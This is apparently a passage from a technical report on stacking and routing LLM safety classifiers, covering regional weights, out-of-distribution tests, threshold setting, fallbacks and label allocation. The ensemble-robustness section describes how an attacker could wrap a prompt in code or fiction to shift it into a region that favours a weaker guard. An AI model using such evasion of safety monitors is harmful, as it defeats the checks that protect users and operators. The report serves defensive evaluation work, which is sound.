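The operator therefore needs evidence that the correlations are about right, and the labels provide very little. Four regions have six pairwise correlations and 20 regions have 190, while each classifier has only one number per region. In practice, the correlations have to come from other data. For American states, pollsters have decades of results and demographic data. For languages, an operator could use a shared script, a common ancestor or the amount of text each guard's developer used for training, where that is known. One workable formula for the correlation between two regions is $e^{-d/\ell}$, where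 $d$ is a measured distance between them and $\ell$ is a single number that the operator estimates.

The operator needs a distance that predicts how similar two regions are in the classifiers' relative performance. Two closely related languages can differ in this respect if one guard was trained on only one of them. Distances between embeddings are easy to get but may be a poor guide, since Biswas's detectors handled a set of jailbreaks well even though its embeddings were easy to tell apart from those of the original attacks. The operator can test a distance by taking pairs of regions with many labels and checking whether the closer pairs have more similar weights. In the running example, three well-labelled regions give only three pairs, which is too few for this test, so the operator has little basis for a correlated prior.

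### No direct test on safety classifiers

No published work appears to test hierarchical stacking on safety classifiers. The closest work either keeps the weights fixed or varies them another way.

*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) stacks harm detectors that use the internal representations of four language models from the Qwen and Llama families. A small neural network, trained on held-out data, combines the detectors' outputs without any regions or pooling. The best of the eleven possible combinations used three detectors and had an average F1 of 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for the best single detector. Part of that one-point gain may come from selecting the best of eleven results. Pairs from different families tended to do better than pairs from the same family, which fits the earlier evidence that combining helps when classifiers make different errors. Since combining detectors gained so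 little here, partial pooling may add little more on mixed benchmarks, though it could still help a lot in a rare region without raising the average much.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) raises a problem that the examples of wells and polls cannot test. It points out that work on hardening ensembles against attacks has concentrated on the individual models and neglected the component that sets their weights. An attacker who can influence that component may get it to give the most weight to a model that the attack has already fooled. Regional weights make this possible, because an attacker can add code or a fictional frame to move a prompt into a region that favours the weaker guard. Partial pooling limits the damage somewhat. Switching region can change a combined score by at most 0.1 if A's weight ranges from 0.5 to 0.6 across regions, but by up to 0.8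 if separate weights range from 0.1 to 0.9.

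## Testing the weights on kinds of prompt left out of fitting

Weights fitted to labelled prompts have to work on later prompts, and conditions can change in three ways. The mix of known regions can change, for example if the low-resource language grows from 3% of prompts to 30%. Prompts can come from a region with no labels, such as the web pages that an AI agent fetches. Or the definition of harm can change, as when the operator starts prohibiting advice on drug doses.

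The operator can detect a new mix of prompts by counting the prompts in each region, which requires no new labels. An unlabelled region is easier to overlook in the running example, because the operator's rules put every prompt that fits no other region into everyday chat, including fetched web pages. A change in what counts as harm doesn't alter the prompts or the scores, so the operator can detect it only from newly labelled prompts. The old labels on questions about doses are then wrong, and the operator has to relabel those questions because adjusting the weights can't compensate for wrong labels.

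The published tests of AID and BAGEL cover none of these changes, since each used the same sources for fitting and testing.

### The claim of immunity

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relationship between inputs and labels the same. Yao and colleagues claim that hierarchical stacking is immune to it. Suppose classifier A gives the true label a probability of 0.9 outside the low-resource language and 0.2 in it, while classifier B gives 0.7 and 0.8. The best fixed weights put all the weight on A if the language makes up 3% of prompts, and all of it on B if the language makes up 30%. The best regional weights use A outside the language and B in it, whatever the mix, so the operator doesn't need to refit them when the mix changes.

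The argument needs three conditions. First, the chance that a given prompt is harmful must stay the same, which rules out a new policy. Second, within each region, the distribution of everything the gate ignores must stay the same. If role-play shifts from fantasy adventures to crime stories, the gate still receives only the role-play label, but a different guard may now be better. Third, every kind of prompt in the new traffic must have had some chance of appearing in the fitting data. The claim therefore covers only a new mix of known regions whose prompts stay much the same.

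Even then, the immunity applies to the weights' target values, not to the accuracy of their estimates. In the language region, the weights are estimated from 60 labels, and partial pooling pulls them towards the shared mean. If pooling leaves A with half the weight there, the true label gets a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8, which lowers the log score by 0.47. Averaged over all traffic, the log score falls by 0.014 when the language makes up 3% of prompts and by 0.14 when it makes up 30%. An operator who expects a region to grow should label more of its prompts in advance.

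The combination's overall false positive rate can also change. If the rate is 10% for prompts in the language and 2% for all others, the overall rate rises from 2.2% to 4.4% as the language becomes more common, even though nothing has changed within any region.

### Importance weighting

Fixed weights are not immune, because they suit the mix of prompts used to fit them. The usual correction is importance weighting, which counts each labelled prompt in proportion to how much more common its kind is in live traffic:

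$$\max_w\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\log\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p_{k,i}\Bigr),\qquad r_i=\frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}.$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the share of such prompts among the labels and $q(x_i)$ is their share of live traffic. In the running example, the calculation could look like this:

| Region | Labelled prompts | Share of labels | Share of live traffic | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 1,200 | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
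| Role-play | 500 | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Source code | 240 | 12% | 15% | 1.25 |
| A low-resource language | 60 | 3% | 30% | 10 |

The 60 prompts in the language now supply 30% of the total weight, so any oddity among them has a large effect on the fit. A rough measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i r_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

The 2,000 labels here give about as much precision as 560 equally weighted labels, and the 462 harmful prompts give about as much as 144 equally weighted ones.

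Yao and colleagues warn that the variance of the importance weights can be infinite. Suppose the weights depend on one continuous, normally distributed feature. If its mean differs by two standard deviations between live traffic and the labelled prompts, 2,000 labels are about as informative as 37 from live traffic. If the mean is the same but the live spread is at least 1.41 times as large, the variance is infinite, and a few extreme prompts can dominate the fit however many labels there are. Capping the weights prevents this, but the fit then no longer matches the live mix exactly.

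For continuous features, an operator can estimate the ratios by training a classifier to tell labelled prompts from live ones and converting its odds into weights. This requires no new labels, but the labelled and live prompts must overlap. Biswas trained such a classifier to tell familiar attacks from new ones, and it separated them almost perfectly. In a case like that, reweighting can't make up for the missing information, because hardly any labelled prompts resemble the live ones.

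### What gates do where they have no data

Suppose the labelled prompts are up to 3,000 characters long, and A becomes steadily more useful as prompts get longer. An agent then fetches a web page of 20,000 characters. Four gates that roughly agree on the longest labelled prompts would treat the page very differently:

| Gate | Weight on A at 3,000 characters | Weight on A at 20,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
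| Linear formula | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| Softmax of a linear formula | 0.80 | 0.9999 |
| Nearest labelled prompts | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Pooled weights that return to the mean | about 0.8 | 0.65 |

The linear gate extends its fitted line, $w_A=0.5+0.1L$, where $L$ is the prompt's length in thousands of characters. B's weight is $0.5-0.1L$, which is −1.5 for the web page ($L=20$). If A scores the page 0.3 and B scores it 0.6, the combined score is −0.15, which is not a probability, and a higher score from B would lower it further. A softmax keeps both weights positive but gives B almost no weight, without evidence from prompts of that length to support doing so.

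Yes-or-no features fail less badly. If a web page is not role-play, code or in the low-resource language, the feature-weighted stack gives it the baseline weights, which are those for everyday chat. These weights worked for everyday chat, though they may be quite wrong for a web page.

A neighbour gate always returns neighbours, however distant they are. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, measured where those neighbours come from in routers that choose which general-purpose language model should answer a question. They removed each question's own benchmark from the labelled data in two benchmark collections, RouterBench and SPROUT. On average, a single other benchmark then supplied 78% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours in RouterBench and 84% in SPROUT. That benchmark was seldom the one that best predicted how the models would compare on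 the held-out questions. The neighbours matched on topic or wording, which helps little if another property determines which model does better.

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, suggests caution or a fallback when the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour is unusually large compared with the distances in the training data. An operator could switch to fixed weights in such cases.

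Pooled weights provide a fallback for a new region because, under the hierarchical model, its log-odds come from the same distribution as those of the other regions. In the earlier example, where that distribution has a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.5, A gets a weight of about 0.55. If the model is correct, the right weight has a 95% chance of lying between 0.31 and 0.76. The operator can report this range along with the weight.

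With continuous features, however, the return to the mean depends on the model's form. The additive version of hierarchical stacking extrapolates like the softmax gate in the table. Yao and colleagues also describe a version with a Gaussian process prior, which gives the weights at two inputs a correlation of $e^{-(d/\rho)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the inputs and $\rho$ is a length scale. If the weights at one input are known precisely, their deviation from the mean shrinks to 37% of its size one length scale away and to 2% two length scales away.

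### Leaving out one region at a time

A leave-one-region-out test imitates the arrival of an unlabelled region:

1. Remove every prompt in one region, along with any near-copies in other regions.
2. Using only the remaining regions, refit the calibration curves and the gate, and choose the threshold again. If the gate has a penalty, choose it by leaving out each of the remaining regions in turn.
3. Apply the result to the removed region without further changes, and record the log score, recall and false positive rate.
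4. Do the same for learned fixed weights, the plain average, and whichever single classifier did best on the remaining regions.
5. Repeat this for every region, and report each result as well as the average.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. A calibration curve fitted to all 2,000 prompts already contains information about how each classifier scores the removed region. A threshold chosen on the removed region hides the failure the operator most needs to know about, because no one can choose a threshold this way for unlabeled prompts. Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely between left-out datasets.

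No regional weights are fitted for the removed region, so the test measures how well the gate's fallback works there. An operator still needs ordinary held-out prompts to find out whether regional weights help in regions that have labels. If a gate beats fixed weights by 0.02 in log score in known regions but loses by 0.10 in new ones, it is the better choice only when new regions make up less than about 17% of traffic.

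Removing everyday chat also removes 1,200 of the 2,000 labels, so a poor result could come from having less data. To check, the operator can fit the same method to 800 prompts drawn from all four regions and test it on everyday chat prompts outside that sample. Any difference between the two fits' results on everyday chat is then due to leaving that region out of fitting.

Leaving out one region can be too easy a test if a similar region stays in the fitting data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench separately, the classifier caught 71% of their harmful requests, compared with 45% when both were left out together. But for jailbreaks and for injections hidden in outside data, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by a point or less. An operator with several low-resource languages should therefore also try leaving all of them out at once.

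With four regions, the test gives only four results, and the result for the low-resource language is based on 12 harmful prompts. The test can reveal a gate that fails badly, but it can't measure a small average advantage.

### Datasets that give away the label

Fomin's study is the most thorough test of this kind on malicious prompts. It uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, hidden injections, attempts to extract passwords, office emails and ordinary questions. The study's main classifier, a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, had an AUC of 0.996 with random folds and 0.912 with one dataset left out at a time.

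Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training:

| Dataset | Malicious | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password attempts) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
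| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron is one of the datasets in which every prompt has the same label, so a classifier can infer the label from the formatting. When Enron is left out of training, most of the remaining emails contain attacks, which may be why the classifier's false positive rate on Enron rises from 0.8% to 17.4%.

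Single-label datasets explain only part of the drop, because accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on the five datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels when Fomin left each one out of fitting. The datasets may define an attack differently, in which case part of the gap comes from the differing definitions rather than from unfamiliar prompts. Part of the fall in AUC could also come from comparing scores across datasets. Fomin fitted a separate classifier for each left-out dataset, and if one classifier gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even when each ranks its own prompts well.

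A gate can take the same shortcut. Fomin also tested a prompt-injection detector, Deepset v2, which caught at least 96% of attacks of every type but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI-v2 flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but missed most hidden injections. A gate that recognises datasets could use Deepset v2 for the malicious ones and ProtectAI-v2 for the harmless ones. It would then catch nearly every attack in those datasets with a false positive rate of about 4%, but it would have no basis for choosing between the detectors on a new source. Each region used for fitting a gate therefore needs both harmful and harmless prompts.

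Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Giving small datasets more weight lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of injections but lowered it by 34 points on another, for an overall loss of 1.75 points. Some of what identifies a dataset also seems to help in recognising attacks.

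Results on one model may not carry over to another. When the InjecAgent dataset was left out of fitting, a classifier using Llama-3.1-8B's activations caught 98.9% of the dataset's attacks, while one using Qwen-3.5-2B's activations caught none.

### RouteGuard and GuardZoo

Fomin tested individual classifiers, while Mo and colleagues tested a complete routing system, RouteGuard, on familiar and unfamiliar sources. Their dataset, GuardZoo, draws on nine existing collections and sorts unsafe conversations into 15 categories. Three language models labelled every conversation. Mo and colleagues kept the models' label for the 20,133 conversations where all three agreed on the verdict and the categories, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. Relabelling all nine collections under one policy largely rules out differing definitions of harm as an explanation for the results.

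RouteGuard has five experts, which cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Each is a copy of the guard model Qwen3Guard-0.6B, trained to name the violations in its own field and to output "none" otherwise. The router is another Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It reads the conversation and lists the experts to use. The system reports every violation those experts find. If the router lists no experts, the system labels the conversation safe.

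The router therefore does much of the classifying itself. An expert can clear a prompt that the router flags as possibly harmful, but it can't flag one that the router classifies as harmless.

Mo and colleagues held out two sources, ToxicChat and an OpenAI moderation set, and used 80% of the data from the other seven for training. They compared RouteGuard with single guards trained on the same data, and with simpler routers that sent conversations to the same five experts. One of these used the nearest labelled conversations, and another was a small neural network on an embedding. F1 for finding unsafe texts fell sharply for all of them:

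| F1 on unsafe texts | Familiar sources | Held-out sources | Held-out, if error rates had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour router | 71 | 29 | about 58 |
| Small neural router | 80 | 51 | about 64 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 91 | 66 | about 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 90 | 66 | about 69 |

The estimates in the last column are calculated from the published accuracies and F1 scores, and could be off by several points. Together, the published figures imply that 58% to 63% of the familiar test texts are unsafe, compared with 15% to 24% of the held-out ones. F1 falls when unsafe texts become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. With shares of 60% and 20%, this change alone would account for nearly all of the fall in F1 for RouteGuard and Llama Guard, but only part of it for the two simpler routers.

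However, with the same shares, RouteGuard's recall fell from about 97% to 64% and its false positive rate from about 22% to 7%. Llama Guard's recall fell from about 93% to 74% and its false positive rate from about 19% to 13%. On unfamiliar sources the two have almost the same F1, but Llama Guard catches more unsafe texts and RouteGuard raises fewer false alarms. The neighbour router's recall fell from about 60% to 21%. It labels a text safe when its list of experts is empty, so most of its misses probably come from unsafe texts whose nearest neighbours were harmless.

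RouteGuard's clearer advantage is in naming the type of harm. Mo and colleagues measured this on unsafe texts using micro F1, which pools all the category labels so that common categories count most, and macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the 15 categories. On held-out sources, RouteGuard-8B had a micro F1 of 53.0, compared with 46.4 for Llama Guard. Its macro F1 lead was much smaller, at 30.4 to 28.9, so it probably gained little on rare categories. On familiar sources, it led the best single guard by less than half a point on both measures. More accurate category labels help an operator who responds differently to, say, self-harm and cyberattacks, but they don't change which texts the system flags.

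Specialising seems to help some experts more than others. On familiar sources, the small agent-safety expert had a macro F1 of 94.4 in its field, compared with 80.6 for a guard of the same size trained on all categories. For non-violent misconduct, the general guard was slightly better than the expert. The agent-safety result may not carry over to new sources, because ToxicChat and the moderation set are not made up of agent activity.

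When a new threat appears, the operator can train a new expert without changing the others, but has to retrain the router on a sample of old and new data. In a simulation with a 20% sample, the system kept more of its ability to name categories than a single guard fine-tuned on one field after another.

These results warrant caution. ToxicChat supplies three quarters of the held-out texts, so the test mostly covers one new source. Both held-out sources are public, and the guards underlying all these systems may already have been trained on them. Mo and colleagues also don't report results from running all five experts on every text, which would show whether the router improves on combining them. They point out that new languages and new types of threat remain untested.

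### Routers for general-purpose models

Researchers have tested routing on new kinds of input more often for general-purpose models, where a router picks one model to answer each question. Li trained routers on one RouterBench dataset at a time and tested them on the others. The score is the area under a curve of answer quality against cost, with a maximum of 100:

| Router | Same dataset | Other datasets | Loss |
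|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nearest neighbours | 76.5 | 73.9 | 2.6 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 73.5 | 70.4 | 3.1 |
| Linear | 77.0 | 73.7 | 3.3 |
| Small neural network | 76.5 | 72.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear matrix factorisation | 76.6 | 70.0 | 6.7 |

On other datasets, the router with 100 neighbours beats the linear one by only 0.2 points, and the version with 10 neighbours is among the worst. This is weak support for Li's conclusion that neighbour methods are more robust because they adapt to each new question. Averaging over 100 neighbours may help mainly because it brings the estimates closer to each model's overall average. The comparison also leaves out always using the best single model, so we can't tell from it whether any of the routers is worth having on unfamiliar questions.

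Torti and colleagues included that option, leaving out each benchmark in turn and choosing the best single model using only the remaining ones. When they ignored cost, no router beat that model on the left-out questions. In RouterBench, several routers scored exactly the same as the best single model, apparently because they nearly always chose it.

Some routers did better when cost counted. Torti and colleagues subtracted a penalty for cost from the quality of each answer, and averaged the results over 13 penalties from zero upwards:

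| Mean score after cost | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| 100 nearest neighbours, text embedding | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| 100 nearest neighbours, internal representation | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| Family Adaptation, text embedding | 0.701 | 0.760 |
| Family Adaptation, internal representation | 0.716 | 0.777 |

The internal representation comes from a deep layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neighbouring prompts in this representation call for the same form of answer, multiple-choice or free text, much more often than neighbours in the text embedding do. In RouterBench, restricting the text embedding to neighbours with the same form of answer raised its score to 0.697, which recovered most of the gain from using the internal representation. The same restriction recovered much less in SPROUT, so the internal representation must capture something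 else that matters there. SafeRoute's results are similar, since its router generalised fairly well with the small guard's internal representation but overfitted with a separate language model's embedding.

Family Adaptation replaces the neighbours with a classifier that estimates how much a question resembles each known benchmark. It then averages the models' results on those benchmarks in the same proportions. An operator could combine regional weights in a similar way:

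$$w_k(x)=\sum_{j} P(\text{region } j\mid x)\,w_{jk}.$$

A prompt judged 60% likely to be role-play and 40% likely to be code would get a blend of the weights for those two regions. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, a prompt unlike any known region still gets a blend of known weights, and the classifier may even assign it confidently to one region. The operator would still need to check how far the prompt is from the known regions.

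### Why the findings differ

Neighbour routers lost the least in Li's test, only matched or trailed the best single model in Torti's test with a text embedding, and failed badly in the RouteGuard test. Part of the difference comes from how the tests are scored. Li's score rewards routers for choosing cheap models, and those models stay cheap when the questions change. Torti's result without cost depends entirely on predicting which model will answer correctly.

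A poor choice in general routing still sends the question to a model that may well answer it correctly, but if RouteGuard's router wrongly lists no experts, the unsafe text gets through. The router therefore has to detect harm in unfamiliar text as well as choose between experts.

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why so many general routers perform alike. They compared 21 routers on five benchmarks, using familiar kinds of question. The top five were within 0.22 percentage points of each other on average, but the best was 10 to 30 points below an oracle that picks a model with a correct answer whenever there is one. The routers had mostly learned which models are strong overall. On hard questions, which only a few models could answer, they kept choosing the models with the best averages. Thirteen times as much training data, a larger text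 encoder and full fine-tuning together raised accuracy by only 1.24 points.

A router that has mainly learned which models are strong on average will do well on a new dataset if the same models are strong there, and badly otherwise. That would fit both Li's small losses and Torti's finding that routers rarely improve on one good model. A gate may have more to learn about safety classifiers, because their ranking changes between regions by larger margins. But it can't infer the ranking in a region it wasn't fitted on unless some feature of the prompts predicts it.

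The results for general routers aren't direct evidence against stacking, because those routers pick one model and a stack averages several. An average can beat its best member on unfamiliar prompts if the members make different errors, even when nothing is known about the new region. Fixed weights are therefore the baseline for judging prompt-dependent weights in a region without labels.

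## Choosing, deploying and updating the combination

The candidates, from simplest to most complex, are the best single classifier, the plain average, learned fixed weights, pooled regional weights and separate regional weights. An operator can start with the best single classifier and move to a more complex option only if it beats the current choice by more than chance could explain, without performing much worse in any region. If the best single classifier performs as well as a stack of five, it is preferable because it takes about a fifth as much compute to run.

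All five have to be tested on the same prompts. These should include held-out prompts from the known regions and prompts from regions left out of fitting entirely, where both kinds of regional weights have to use their fallback.

### Comparing two candidates prompt by prompt

Suppose the operator has settled on fixed weights and is considering pooled ones. For each held-out prompt, the operator subtracts the log score under fixed weights from the log score under pooled weights, then averages the differences. Prompts that are hard for both candidates mostly cancel out, so this is much more precise than comparing two separate averages. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

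| Region | Prompts | Average gain from pooling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 1,200 | 0.002 | −0.004 to 0.008 |
| Role-play | 500 | 0.020 | 0.002 to 0.038 |
| Source code | 240 | 0.035 | 0.003 to 0.067 |
| A low-resource language | 60 | −0.030 | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| All | 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.002 to 0.017 |

The overall gain from pooled weights is probably real, but they could be causing a loss of as much as 0.13 in the language region. If the operator decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most 0.05 in any region, pooled weights don't meet that limit there. The sensible choice is to use them in the other three regions and keep fixed weights in the language region until there are more labels. Narrowing the language region's interval to ±0.05 would take about 250 labelled prompts.

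For recall or false positive rates, the operator can use the bootstrap, which means drawing a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recomputing the difference between the two candidates, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval. When prompts come in groups, the operator should draw whole groups.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used the bootstrap to compare a toxicity classifier before and after an update. Recall rose by 14.2 points, but the reported interval of 13.1 to 15.3 is too narrow. The published rates imply about 1,650 toxic test texts, which would give a 14-point change a margin of at least 1.7 points either way. The paper pooled predictions from three training runs, so the bootstrap probably treated each text as three independent ones.

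### Signs, causes and remedies

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights don't beat the average or the best single classifier | The classifiers share their errors, or there are too few labels | Keep the simpler option and look for a classifier of a different kind |
| Separate weights win on the fitting labels but lose on new prompts from the same regions | Small regions are fitting noise | Pool the weights |
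| Pooled and fixed weights score the same | The ranking hardly changes between regions, or the intervals are too wide to tell | Keep fixed weights; add labels if the intervals are wide |
| Regional weights win in known regions but lose in left-out ones | The gate has nothing to go on in a new region | Use regional weights only where there are labels |
| The average improves but one region gets worse | Pooling is pulling an unusual region towards the others | Keep fixed weights there if they do better, and label more of its prompts |
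| The gain disappears once the fixed stack has a base rate for each region | The weights had learned which regions contain more harm | Keep the fixed stack with its regional base rates |
| The log score improves but the verdicts don't | Only the calibration has improved | Recalibrate the simpler combination |
| Live false alarms far exceed the target | The operator set the threshold on the wrong kind of harmless prompt | Reset it on recent traffic |

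### Setting the threshold after combining

New weights change the spread of the combined scores, so the threshold has to be set after the weights, using prompts that weren't used to fit them. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), which is about when an assistant should offer help, shows how badly a threshold can transfer between models. The threshold that gave 2% false alarms varied more than threefold across six candidate models, and one model lost 28 F1 points when it used another model's threshold.

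To aim for a false positive rate of 3%, the operator sets the threshold so that 3% of the harmless held-out prompts have combined scores at or above it. The rate in deployment will differ somewhat by chance. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), a target of 5% produced actual rates from 2.4% to 8.6% across 20 random splits, each with 200 texts for setting the threshold and 800 for testing it.

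Setting a threshold on the wrong kind of harmless prompt can cause much larger errors. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for 5% false positives. One detector then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real, harmless prompts from ToxicChat, depending on which of four language models it was applied to. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower rates, so the number of prompts was not the main problem.

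Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but greatly reduced recall. On Llama 2, the detector's average recall over twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For one kind of attack, recall was 11% at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. An operator should therefore check recall over a range of thresholds before choosing one, because a small change in the target false positive rate may improve recall far more than better weights would.

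### One threshold, different rates

A threshold with a 3% false positive rate overall might flag 1% of harmless everyday chat, 8% of harmless role-play, 3% of harmless code and 6% of harmless prompts in the low-resource language. This can happen even if the scores are perfectly calibrated in every region. Harmless role-play often looks harmful, so a calibrated score based on what the classifiers can detect will give many of these prompts a substantial probability of harm.

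With calibrated scores, one threshold can still be the right choice. If a miss costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$, flagging a text is worthwhile when its score exceeds

$$t=\frac{c_f}{c_f+c_m}.$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1 in every region. Separate thresholds make sense when that ratio differs between regions, or when the operator thinks it unfair for the low-resource language to have six times the false positive rate of everyday chat. A higher threshold for that language would let more harmful prompts through.

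Separate thresholds also require many harmless prompts. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated ideas in writing, sets a threshold for a format only if the target rate would produce at least 25 false positives among the texts used to set it. For a 3% rate, that means 833 harmless prompts, and only everyday chat has that many in the running example. A less demanding standard is 95% confidence that the rate is below the target, which requires at least 59 harmless examples for a 5% target and 29 for 10%, according to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026). The language region has 48, so no threshold there could meet the 5% target with that confidence.

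Even a threshold that meets this standard can fail when the traffic changes. In the same study, a threshold with a 10% target flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7%. The probability of flagging that many by chance was about 0.2%, so the test cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold.

### Fallbacks for prompts far from the labels

The system must recognise that a prompt is unfamiliar before it can use a fallback. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the security company Sangfor runs behind its guard. The method computes the average distance from a conversation's embedding to its ten nearest neighbours in the training data, and treats the conversation as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the same measure within the training data.

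About 1% of ordinary traffic will exceed that cutoff, so 100,000 prompts a day would produce about 1,000 false leads even if the traffic had not changed. The method can also miss a familiar request that is disguised in a new way. Ming and colleagues use it only to find new topics of harm, and rely on staff to collect new jailbreak techniques.

Returning to fixed weights takes less compute than any other response to an unfamiliar prompt, and it takes no extra compute if all the classifiers have already run. But it can't help if every classifier gives the prompt a low score.

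A stronger model may catch such a prompt, but it uses more compute. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a small guard of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion, and sends the larger one the cases where the small one is uncertain. Sending it 43% of prompts and 35% of replies gave F1 scores of 77.4 and 65.0, respectively. Sending it 62% and 58% raised them to 81.1 and 70.2. If compute is proportional to model size, the first setting uses about 45% as much on prompts as running the large guard on everything. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a system like this runs the small model on every query, while a router that chooses beforehand doesn't. A stack has to run all its classifiers before it can detect that they disagree.

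Uncertainty alone is a poor trigger for sending a case to a stronger model, because detectors can be very confident about the attacks they miss. A prompt's distance from the labelled prompts is a useful second trigger. The operator can also limit the number of calls to the stronger model. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) chooses which cases to send by the expected benefit of asking that model, and provides a statistical guarantee on the number of calls.

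Human review is the slowest and most expensive option. Reviewing 1,000 unfamiliar prompts a day at one minute each would take about 17 hours of work, and users would have to wait for an answer. Sangfor avoids this by grouping unfamiliar conversations and showing staff only groups of 30 or more. Staff then decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. Ming and colleagues report that adapting the guard to a new threat takes about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours before.

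I would use fixed weights for all unfamiliar prompts, call the stronger model on those where the classifiers disagree, and have people review groups of prompts afterwards. The stronger model should also check a small random sample of the prompts on which the classifiers agree, because otherwise nobody will find the harm that the classifiers all miss.

### Where new labels should go

Suppose the operator can afford labels for 500 more harmful prompts and wants to measure overall recall as precisely as possible. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, gives region $h$ a number of labels

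$$n_h\propto W_h\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)},$$

where $W_h$ is its share of harmful traffic and $r_h$ is the combination's recall there. Regions get more labels if they are larger or if their recall is closer to 50%, where each result is least predictable. For four regions, this gives:

| Share of harmful traffic | Recall | Neyman | Equal | At least 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.95 | 228 | 125 | 199 |
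| 20% | 0.85 | 125 | 125 | 109 |
| 15% | 0.80 | 105 | 125 | 92 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 43 | 125 | 100 |
| *Standard error, overall recall* | | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| *Standard error, smallest region* | | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.049 |

Neyman allocation gives the least precise estimate for the weakest region, because that region hardly affects overall recall. Setting a minimum of 100 labels per region fixes most of this problem and raises the standard error of overall recall only from 0.0128 to 0.0133. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) also recommends minimum quotas, because a small group can matter for safety even if it barely affects the average.

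The operator can't identify harmful prompts before labelling them, so finding one takes more labels where harm is rare. If finding one in region $h$ takes $c_h$ labels on average, the best allocation is the formula above divided by $\sqrt{c_h}$. A region where finding a harmful prompt takes four times as many labels gets half as many harmful prompts, relative to the other regions, as it would without this adjustment.

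Another difficulty is that the formula needs the recalls that the labels are supposed to measure. Estimates from a handful of labels can be badly wrong. If a classifier happens to make no mistakes on a region's first few prompts, its estimated variance there is zero, and a rule that uses this estimate will never sample the region again. Morikawa and colleagues tested such a rule on a classifier's errors on public comments, which were split into five groups. With 2,000 labels, the rule gave 1,506 to one group that should have had 703, and its squared error was 34 times that of the ideal allocation. The squared error of equal allocation was only 1.2 times that of the ideal.

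Their own method allows for the uncertainty. Before each new label, it draws a plausible variance for every group from the labels so far, then samples the group where one more label would help most if those variances were right. Its squared error was within 8% of the ideal. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends a simpler default, which is to label each group in proportion to its size and use Neyman allocation only with well-calibrated predictions of where the model will fail.

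When collecting labels to fit the weights, the operator can oversample prompts on which the classifiers disagree, because prompts with similar scores provide little information about which classifier to trust. If disagreements are five times as likely to be sampled, each one should count one fifth as much in the fit, a correction called importance weighting.

### AEGIS and weights that learn in use

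An operator could also update the weights after every labelled prompt instead of refitting them from time to time. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, proposed this for a set of safety classifiers at NVIDIA, using a much older algorithm called exponential weights, or Hedge. Every classifier starts with a weight of 1. For each prompt, the system picks one classifier at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses its verdict. When the correct label arrives, each classifier's weight changes to

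$$w_k\leftarrow w_k\,e^{-\eta \ell_k},$$

where $\ell_k$ is its loss, for example 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Ghosh and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.05, so a classifier that makes 50 more mistakes than another ends up with 8% of the other's weight.

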